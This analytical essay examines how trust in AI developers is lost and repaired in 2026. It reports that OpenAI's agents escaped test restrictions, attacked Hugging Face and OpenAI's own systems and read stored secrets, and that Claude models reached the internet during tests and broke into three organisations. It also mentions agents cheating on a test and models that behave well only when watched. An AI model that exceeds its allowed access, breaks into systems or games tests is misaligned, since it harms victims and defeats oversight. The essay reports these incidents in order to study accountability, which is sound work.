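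OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a model in training got through a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company also decided to train its most capable models without any internet access until it had better safeguards. OpenAI had used its own agents to look for ways out of its training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service they examined.

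In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done.

Responding to the failures put a real burden on OpenAI while it was racing with Anthropic. One person told reporters that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. The company was also spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records for other incidents, or about $180 million a year at that rate.

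OpenAI had reasons to stop besides lost public trust. Its agents had attacked OpenAI as well, reading 956 stored passwords and other secrets and gaining high-level access to part of its cloud systems. No company could safely have kept training such models in the same way, even if the public had never heard about the attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the August pause also followed early evidence that the next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of danger in OpenAI's own rules on cyberattacks. Cruise and Waymo also had mixed motives when they took more cars off the road than California required.

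The pauses were also short. OpenAI decided when each one ended and could keep selling its existing products in the meantime. Cruise's commercial robotaxis never came back, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than four months after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### A tighter licence

OpenAI did not lose its social licence in 2026. By late November, nobody had shown that it was being denied the customers, money, staff or legal permission it needed. It was selling a new model, and investors were willing to discuss valuing it at more than a trillion dollars.

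OpenAI now has less freedom to act, although most of the new limits are its own promises or have yet to become law. Before July, it could run a dangerous test without telling anyone and decide for itself whether an alert was serious. By October, its strategy chief had to fly to Sydney to apologise for a breach that he agreed was not very sophisticated, and he told politicians there that he would welcome mandatory reporting. The company's social licence is best described as tightened, and how much it has tightened depends on whether the new limits last.

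Grok lost permission to operate in two countries for two or three weeks and got it back after xAI's sister company changed the product. OpenAI lost some users for a few days because of the Pentagon agreement and had to promise better terms.

The third premise therefore needs to be weaker. When people lost trust in an AI developer in 2026, those with power over it usually asked for conditions, such as a restriction on editing photographs, an amended contract or an on-site inspector. They seldom refused to deal with the developer. A developer can usually meet such conditions and carry on, and a regulator who can ask for them has less reason to shut the company down.

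Legislators might respond more strongly to a worse accident. The agents that entered the Medicare portal took statistics, and the ones that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and patients had died, legislators might not have accepted an apology and a promise to report future incidents sooner.

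## Whether one company's failure harms the whole industry

One company's failure can hurt its competitors or help them. After OpenAI's agents got into Australian government websites, a parliamentary committee proposed inspectors and reporting rules for every leading AI company. But when people deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract, Anthropic gained users. The fourth premise, that the loss falls on the company that failed, holds only where people can tell AI companies apart and treat them differently.

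### Reputation as a shared resource

In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued that companies can damage a shared reputation, which they called a "reputation commons", much as fishing crews can deplete a fishery. Each crew keeps the fish it catches, but every crew suffers when the fish run out, so each has a reason to catch too many.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) explains that companies share a reputation when one company's behaviour changes what people think of the others. A careless company then harms careful ones. This does not happen if outsiders can judge each company separately.

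People also treat companies alike for reasons other than ignorance. Governments often write one rule for a whole industry because it is easier to administer. When the American government could not work out which companies had filled particular toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. Campaigners may boycott a famous company whose competitors behave just as badly, so every company in the industry has to worry about being boycotted next.

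Investors seem to expect this kind of spillover. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study in which a recall by one drug company lowered the value of 50 competitors' shares by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company that had made them.

### Two developers and an accident

Suppose two AI developers of equal size, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a model. Either can skip three months of safety tests and earn an extra $60 million by selling its model sooner. Skipping the tests adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident, which would cost the industry $1 billion in lost customers and stricter rules. The expected loss is $100 million, so skipping the tests would, on average, cost the two companies together more than it earns.

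Now suppose the public cannot tell Alder from Birch and blames both equally. If only Alder skips its tests, it gains $60 million, bears $50 million of the expected loss and comes out $10 million ahead. Birch also expects to lose $50 million, even though it ran its tests.

| | Birch tests | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | Both 0 | Alder −$50m, Birch +$10m |
| **Alder skips** | Alder +$10m, Birch −$50m | Both −$40m |

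Alder is $10 million better off skipping the tests whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. If both therefore skip them, each ends up $40 million worse off than if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Landemore and Tang hope the AI race is not one.

In general, skipping the tests pays when

g > s × p × L

where g is the gain from speed, p is the added chance of an accident, L is the industry's total loss and s is the share of that loss that falls on the careless company. With these numbers, Alder has a reason to do its tests only if its share is above 60%. In an industry of ten equal companies its share would be 10%, and its expected loss only $10 million. A small newcomer therefore has the least reason to protect the industry's reputation.

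Racing can be profitable even when the careless company bears the whole loss. If being early were worth $150 million, Alder would skip the tests despite an expected loss of $100 million. It would also skip them if its managers wrongly believed that the added chance of an accident was only 2 percentage points, because the expected loss would then seem to be $20 million. A company that expects the first developer of superintelligence to dominate the world economy would value being early at far more than $150 million.

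The calculation also leaves out the people the accident hurts. If 200 hospital patients die and no court makes Alder pay, their deaths cost the company money only through lost trust.

### When customers move to a competitor

The result changes if people can tell the companies apart. Suppose an accident costs Alder $1.2 billion and Birch gains $200 million from customers who switch. The industry still loses $1 billion, but Alder's loss is now 120% of that total. Skipping the tests would gain Alder $60 million but cost it an expected $120 million, and Birch could profit from having been careful.

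One company's failure is more likely to harm companies that resemble it. Barnett and King found that after an accident at a chemical plant, companies with a plant in the same branch of the industry did roughly 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points worse on the stock market than other chemical companies. Frontier AI developers train the same general kind of model by broadly similar methods, so if one developer's model breaks out of a test environment, people can reasonably suspect that the others' models might too.

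One company's failure is less likely to harm the others when people can see that the companies behave differently. Anthropic had publicly refused the terms that people thought OpenAI had accepted from the Pentagon, so users angry at OpenAI knew they could switch to Anthropic. People have a much harder time comparing how two companies run their internal tests.

Whether one company's failure harms the others also depends on what people can use instead. Barnett and King mention that contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, including those of companies whose spinach was clean. Shoppers could easily buy a different vegetable, but a programmer who depends on AI is more likely to try another developer's model than to go back to writing everything by hand.

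After an accident at one company, customers may move to a more careful competitor while legislators pass a law that imposes costs on the whole industry. If Birch, the careful competitor, gains $200 million in new business but the law costs each company $300 million, Birch still loses $100 million.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 convinced American nuclear companies that they shared a reputation. In December of that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Rees, *Hostages of Each Other*, 1994).

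After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. At that time INPO inspected all 66 American nuclear sites every two years. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant, and the team usually had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry. Experts who joined for a single inspection could not come from the company that ran the plant.

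INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Chief executives could not easily dismiss criticism from people who ran the same kind of plant. They also knew that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reported serious problems to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

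Rees drew on well over 100 interviews and concluded that safety practices had been appalling before the Three Mile Island accident and improved dramatically afterward. INPO was not solely responsible, because government rules and other things also changed after the accident. Safer plants did not restore the industry's freedom to expand. Barnett and King noted in 2008 that regulators had not approved a new American nuclear plant since the accident, although cost may have been as much of an obstacle as distrust.

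INPO tried to make the worst operators better, which is a sensible response if people will blame the whole industry anyway. It kept the grades secret, so they did not help the public tell good operators from bad ones. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the oil spill commission thought an industry's reputation ultimately depends on its "lowest-performing members".

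AI resembles nuclear power in some ways that would favour inspection by other companies. There are few frontier developers, and government inspectors would struggle to match their expertise. But King and Lenox point out that regulation had reduced competition between nuclear companies. AI developers compete, so an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's unreleased models would learn things of great commercial value to OpenAI. Nuclear operators also need a government licence, whereas American developers can train a model without one.

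In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, proposes a self-regulatory organisation for AI that Congress would authorise. It would set and enforce standards, certify evaluators and respond to incidents. Unlike a purely voluntary group, it would have legal backing, which INPO's history suggests is essential. Nguyen does not say how competitors could inspect one another without revealing their secrets.

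### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American chemical industry's reputation was already falling. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

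In late 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association made Responsible Care, its voluntary code, a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution and talking to neighbours. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. Nobody outside the industry had to check the results, and by the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for breaking the code.

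King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Members were dirtier than average for their branch of the industry when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no sign that membership had helped.

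Barnett and King asked instead whether the programme reduced spillover. They studied 735 companies and 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. Like the research on data breaches, theirs was an event study, but it tracked other companies' share prices in the five days after each accident.

| Period | Typical loss to other companies in the same branch after an average accident |
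|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

Over the whole period, a company that had an average accident lost about 1.4% of its value, so a competitor with no part in the Bhopal accident could lose nearly as much as a company usually lost from its own accident. In terms of the example, Alder's share of the loss was small.

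Barnett and King also found that members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident, but an accident at a member company did less harm to other companies. They think this was because of members' outreach, such as plant tours and quick explanations after an accident, though they did not measure it. Joining therefore mainly protected a company's competitors, so it is a little surprising that so many companies joined. King and Lenox found that large, well-known companies were more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to lose if the industry's reputation suffered.

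The decline in spillover might have had other causes. Memories of Bhopal may have faded, for instance, although Barnett and King found that the number of days since the disaster did not explain their results. As with data breaches, share prices may also understate how angry the public was.

Taken together, the two studies suggest that the programme protected the industry from its members' accidents without making members pollute less. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants, after allowing for toxicity.

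Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, appears to have done better on accidents than on pollution. A companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimated that joining prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Another method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the lower figure suggests that the programme did more than improve public relations. An explosion makes the news and frightens people far away, so companies that want to protect a shared reputation may work harder to prevent explosions than to reduce gradual pollution.

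Third-party certification, which Responsible Care began to require in 2005, may have helped. Preliminary results from Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) show that members' emissions then fell compared with those of other chemical plants, although members still polluted more and their emissions did not start to fall at a faster rate.

A similar code for AI might give developers good reason to stop their models from hacking into hospitals' computer systems, because everybody would hear about it. It might do much less about a hidden danger, such as a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. And if companies learned from the code how to explain their accidents well, they could suffer less from one another's failures without making their models any safer.

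### Intrusions at several AI developers

Nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the incidents involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic.

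Anthropic found the intrusions by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of the runs were affected. The company deserves credit for looking, but it began the review only after OpenAI's announcement. It apparently had not recognised the intrusions when they happened.

OpenAI's victim had gone public first, whereas Anthropic reviewed its records and reported what it found. But press reports grouped the two cases together. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) mentioned OpenAI's rogue models in its first sentence, and Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) did much the same. Someone who read only the headlines would have learned that AI models were hacking companies, but little about which developer had been more careful.

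The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was more cautious. In *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, it told business clients that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Later reports of similar incidents at Google and Meta made a pattern more plausible.

Anthropic also urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. This was good advice that also served Anthropic's interest, because a company with three intrusions looks better if its competitors find some too. Anthropic's disclosure similarly helped OpenAI by making OpenAI's failure look less unusual. Spillover can therefore protect the company that failed first, since people who blame the whole industry have less reason to leave that company.

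Without before-and-after polls, nobody can say whether the public distinguished between the developers. Most Americans probably did not draw fine distinctions, since most had no opinion of Anthropic in the spring.

Officials sometimes single out one developer, as Indonesia and Malaysia did when they blocked Grok but not other chatbots. But the Australian committee wanted to prevent future intrusions by any company's agents, so it had little reason to leave out OpenAI's competitors.

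Investors' reactions are harder to judge. By November they had not obviously abandoned either OpenAI or Anthropic. While both companies were private, nobody could compare their share prices before and after the incidents, as Barnett and King did for chemical companies. Meta and Google's parent company are publicly traded, but both earn most of their money from advertising, which could hide any effect.

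### Safety as a selling point

If customers paid more for safety, a careful developer could profit from its caution, and spillover from other companies' failures would matter less. Nguyen reports that executives at Council on Foreign Relations meetings in 2026 wanted assurances that AI was reliable, secure, confidential and safe. The executives described such assurances as a competitive advantage for American AI.

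This is encouraging, but the executives mostly wanted protection for their own organisations. A bank will pay for a model that keeps its customers' records private. It has much less reason to pay for precautions against a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, because it would get the same protection if other banks paid instead. OpenAI marketed its November model on performance and price, which is consistent with this.

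Customers also need a way to check a safety claim. Barnett and King argue that membership of a scheme shows a company is better than its competitors only under certain conditions. Joining must be too costly for bad companies but worthwhile for good ones, somebody credible must check compliance, and customers must be able to reward the companies that pass. Responsible Care did not meet these conditions in its early years because dirty companies could join and nobody outside the industry checked them. An AI developer that simply calls itself careful doesn't meet them either, because a careless competitor can make the same claim.

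A company that sells itself on safety may also suffer more from a safety lapse. When outsiders gained access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, in Tom's Hardware, judged the lapse against Anthropic's marketing of itself as the responsible developer. People could see Anthropic as hypocritical for a mistake that would only seem careless at another company. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes.

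Safety advertising can even add to the spillover. A grocer who advertises that her spinach contains no dangerous bacteria may win a few customers from the shop next door, but she will also remind people that spinach can make them ill. A developer that warns about its competitors' models escaping control has the same problem, because it sells a similar model.

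## How AI companies build and repair trust

Customers can rarely check an AI developer's claim that it is careful, and after a failure they have less reason to believe it. The developer can apologise, deny responsibility or accept new controls. Psychologists have tested how well these responses restore trust, though mostly in cases far less serious than an escaped AI model.

### Apology and denial

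In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a video of a job interview for a senior tax accountant. The recruiter had heard that in her last job the applicant filed a return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough (a competence failure), and others that she had done it deliberately (an integrity failure). She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

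In a second experiment, 444 students watched the same interview and then read a ruling by the state accountancy board that either cleared the applicant or found her guilty. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers are better for her.

| Accusation | Response | Her integrity, guilt uncertain | Willingness to hire her, guilt uncertain | Willingness to hire her, guilt proved |
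|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Apology | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Cheated deliberately | Apology | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Cheated deliberately | Denial | 4.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

While an applicant's guilt was uncertain, apologising helped her if she was accused of ignorance, because she could fix that by studying. It hurt her if she was accused of cheating, because the apology confirmed that she cheats.

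When the students knew the job applicant was guilty, they were much less willing to hire her if she had denied it than if she had apologised. But apologising for deliberate cheating did not improve their view of her integrity, which they rated at 2.6 if she had apologised and 2.7 if she had denied it.

Neither response restored trust completely. In a pilot study with 71 other students, willingness to hire her was 5.3 before they heard the accusation of ignorance and 4.8 before they heard the accusation of cheating. Both ratings are higher than those she received with the better response.

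Fuoli et al. point out that these experiments conflict with the usual advice to companies, which is to apologise. Apologising is still better for an AI developer, because denial helps a guilty party only while nobody can prove the guilt, and computer records, worried staff or outside researchers could supply the proof. Saying nothing is no safer. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) argue in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that a refusal to comment is a poor response to both kinds of failure, because it neither answers the accusation nor promises improvement.

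A developer may be tempted to describe an integrity failure as a competence failure. The applicant filed the same tax return in both versions of the video, and only the explanation differed. In the medicine example, the developer apologised for a forgotten test when its managers had overruled a warning. The apology might have worked well if the newspaper had not obtained the company's messages.

### Repairing a whole company

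A company is harder to repair than a job applicant's reputation, because many people may have contributed to the failure. In 2009, Gillespie and Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, proposed four stages:

1. The company promptly admits the failure, expresses regret, announces an investigation and stops anything that is still dangerous.
2. It finds out what went wrong throughout the organisation and publishes the findings.
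3. It apologises for what the investigation found, compensates the people it harmed and changes how it works.
4. It checks whether the changes are working and corrects them if they are not.

Gillespie and Dietz distinguish between controls that stop people from misbehaving again and displays of good behaviour, such as apologies and compensation. They expect displays to work better after a competence failure. They expect controls to work better after an integrity failure, because a dishonest company can behave honestly for as long as doing so serves its interests.

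This theory describes how employees regain trust in their employer, and Gillespie and Dietz did not test it. It still helps locate the weak points in OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI completed the first stage quickly once it had evidence that its agents were responsible. But the outside investigators it invited looked at only one week, and the trouble had begun in May. Gillespie and Dietz warn that a partial diagnosis can lead to reforms that miss the cause. They also warn that employees often know enough to expose a false account, as OpenAI's staff tried to do when they showed reporters their ignored emails.

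In the third, more substantial stage, OpenAI stopped training for 11 days and cut its most capable models off from the internet. These are controls, the type of reform that Gillespie and Dietz recommend when people doubt a company's motives, but OpenAI can remove them whenever it likes.

### Why a promise needs a penalty

Suppose a developer promises to monitor every dangerous internal test, but could earn an extra $100 million by skipping the monitoring and releasing a model sooner. The developer deposits $300 million with a third party and agrees to forfeit the money if it breaks its promise.

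If outsiders are certain to notice a breach, the developer has no financial reason to skip the monitoring. But if there is only a 25% chance that they will notice, it can expect to forfeit $75 million, so breaking the promise pays. In general, a company that cares only about money keeps its promise when

q × H > g

where q is the chance that outsiders detect a breach, H is what the company then loses and g is what it gains by breaking the promise. In this example, q must be above one in three. A huge penalty is useless if nobody can see inside the company, and perfect visibility is useless if nothing happens to a company that breaks its word.

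Economists call such a deposit a hostage. Raub (2009) explains in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* that a voluntary hostage can bind the person making a promise and reveal something about their intentions. A developer that planned to skip its monitoring would be reluctant to risk $300 million, so one that offers the money is probably sincere. A compulsory offer reveals much less, because a dishonest company would have to make it too.

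Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, tested in Japan whether voluntary commitments restore trust better than imposed ones. In one experiment, participants read a real newspaper article about an incident caused by a well-known maker of musical instruments. Some then read that the company had offered to accept outside monitoring and penalties for future dishonesty, while others read that it had agreed to the same terms after stakeholders demanded them. Only the voluntary offer made participants see the company as more trustworthy. In a further experiment, a voluntary offer also affected what participants did when their own interests were at stake.

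Imposed monitoring gives a company the same incentive to behave as voluntary monitoring, even if it does nothing for the company's image. After a cow in Japan was found to have BSE, the government greatly strengthened its checks on beef, but consumers still avoided beef for a long time. Voluntary monitoring looks better, but a company may be free to end it. For AI to be both safe and trusted, the best arrangement is one that a company enters willingly and cannot easily leave, such as the local board in Slovic's survey that had the authority to close the nuclear plant.

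### Cheap and costly ways to win trust

Advertising is weak evidence that a company is careful, because careless companies can buy it too. Small gestures may not help much either. Imada et al. (2023) found that an apology with a trivial payment was no more effective than an apology alone.

Public-benefit projects cost more and are harder to fake. If Anthropic's models helped cure a cancer, doctors could check that patients had recovered. The cure would show great ability and perhaps benevolence, but it would reveal little about whether Anthropic can control its models or would admit to losing control of one.

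Incident reports are more relevant to safety. They harm a developer's reputation, so people have reason to believe the damaging parts, but less reason to believe that a report is complete. Anthropic volunteered its search of old test runs despite the harm to its reputation, but outsiders could not tell what the search had missed without seeing the same records. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the research group METR was investigating those incidents by October.

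Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous, and reports on the risks that remain. Readers can compare a company's conduct with these documents, but only experts can judge the reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic's willingness to have the report reviewed is a better reason to trust the company than the report is.

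A company can also rewrite its framework. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a careful company that pauses alone may leave the race to careless ones. But competitors were just as likely to keep going when Anthropic made the pledge. Anthropic dropped it when keeping it looked likely to put the company at a disadvantage, which is when people most needed the pledge. Anyone who trusted Anthropic because of it now has reason to trust the company's other voluntary promises less, including ones it sincerely intends to keep.

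Supporting regulation can solve this problem, because a company cannot repeal a law on its own. Amodei favours a body similar to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). But a developer risks little by supporting a general idea while legislators show no sign of acting on it. Supporting a specific bill that would delay its own products is better evidence that it is sincere.

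### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay calling for slower progress in AI, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the kind of access employees have. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Keeping these pledges would raise the chance of detection, q, because evaluators could watch a model during training and question staff as well as test the finished product.

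Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

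AI companies reasonably fear that describing how a model was trained might help a competitor copy it, but the same description might also explain why the model is dangerous. Someone has to decide which facts to remove, and if the developer decides, readers need to know that it has removed something.

On 15 October, Anthropic took a step towards outside scrutiny of its safety work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material, so Anthropic would risk public criticism if it hid too much.

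OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the terms, praises the choice of evaluators and criticises the access they were given. The table compares the main arrangements at both companies.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
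| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) | One training run in the first phase |
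| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models by studying their inner workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's agreements are useful but fall well short of employee-level access. thezvi notes that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain people. None of the evaluators is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and it and Transluce plan a second, broader assessment in early 2027. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

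Those dismissals may also make the evaluators' work harder, because employees may now tell them as little as possible. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers, Balesni and Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

The small number of evaluators is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell said "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that METR's staff would struggle to read everything they now had access to. Six people who choose what to examine could still catch a serious problem, and they are more valuable than a larger team that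 sees only what the company selects.

Evaluators must also be willing to offend the company that gives them access. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for this work, although developers give it free access to their models. Its criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that it has kept its independence. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it. They have a commercial interest in keeping out large consulting firms, but they are right about the conflict of interest.

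### The White House accord

On 29 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's pledge, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers companies' internal controls and use of outside auditors. Formosa Deportiva reports that Trump encouraged developers to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and praised their "tremendous self-policing". The accord is not legally enforceable, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

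The accord has a low H in the formula, because a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The signatures are also weak evidence of any one company's intentions. Six companies signed together at the White House, and a refusal would have been conspicuous, so even a developer that planned to do nothing had reason to sign.

An accord can still help if developers have avoided outside scrutiny only because their competitors did. A company that expects all its competitors to admit auditors has less reason to fear falling behind. But the accord did not settle how much auditors may see, who pays them or whom they report to, so each company can choose an auditor and terms that suit it.

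By late November, Anthropic had evaluators at work and OpenAI had signed contracts with its own. Both had promised to do this before the accord existed, so the accord can't explain much of this progress. It may even have made the stronger pledge Altman made on 12 September easier to abandon. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, without mentioning that pledge. thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord. If so, OpenAI met the accord's weaker terms while breaking Altman's pledge.

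The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating AI developers in the autumn, could give the accord more force because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. It might act against a developer that falsely told customers that independent experts had checked a model. The FTC could do much less about a vague promise to work with an auditor, so a company that wants to be believed should state exactly what its auditors may see.

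### Do warnings frighten people or earn their trust?

AI executives often warn that their own industry could cause a catastrophe. Some people blame these warnings for the public's dislike of AI, and Axios ran a 2026 article headlined "AI CEOs are scaring America". Others suspect that the warnings are a kind of marketing, because describing a product as dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

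In his August post about a "crisis of trust", Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the public's negative view, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026). He thought most people would find an advertisement saying that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". Until then he wanted to be honest about the risks. According to Ma, he said this was no worse for public trust than ignoring them and might be better.

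The critics and Amodei may both be right, because a warning can make people more afraid of AI and also make them think that the person who gave it is honest. Morning Consult's May survey gives Amodei some support. Many Americans in it already thought that AI companies play down legitimate concerns, and saying less about the risks would probably confirm their suspicion.

Eiser and White's finding that a false alarm can raise trust does not apply well to AI executives, because the managers in that study acted on their warning by shutting down the plant. An executive who says that AI might kill everyone and then trains a more powerful model is asking the public to believe the warning and accept the risk. People may reasonably conclude that he is exaggerating or reckless.

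Like a promise, a warning is more believable when the company loses something by making it. When OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not safe enough to release, it was left with no new model to sell in October. A company loses much less by publishing a warning alongside a price list, and marketing remains a plausible explanation for such a warning.

Executives also change their message when their interests change. Ma reports that Amodei once predicted AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs and later described it as multiplying what workers produce. Altman also became more optimistic, and both men's companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether new evidence about jobs or the coming share sales changed their message.

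Amodei's hope that AI's benefits will restore trust is only partly convincing. Americans' growing use of chatbots has not made them trust AI companies more. A cure for cancer would benefit people far more than help writing emails, but vaccines have saved millions of lives and Americans' support for vaccination has still fallen. People who think a company is dishonest may buy its products because they are useful and still think it is dishonest.

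### More trust than a company deserves

The methods that repair trust can also work for a company that has not changed. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an applicant who had cheated deliberately did best by lying, as long as nobody found out. Similarly, an AI developer that apologises well could recover its reputation before it knows how to contain its models.

In 2009, Gillespie and Dietz reported that industry commentators had called BP "very brave" for admitting responsibility for a fatal 2005 fire at its Texas City refinery and compensating the bereaved families. The following year, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The two accidents happened in different parts of a large company, so the second does not prove that the apology for the first was insincere. But BP's good response to the first accident was not reliable evidence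 that it would prevent the next.

Misplaced trust is especially dangerous with AI because it can give a developer more freedom just as its models become more capable. A legislator who hears that independent experts work inside OpenAI may see less need for a law. She may not know that one team will stay for six weeks or that another will study a single training run. METR had asked to examine OpenAI's internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as its example, but the first phase of its agreement does not include that work.

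## How calls to ban superintelligence affect what firms can do

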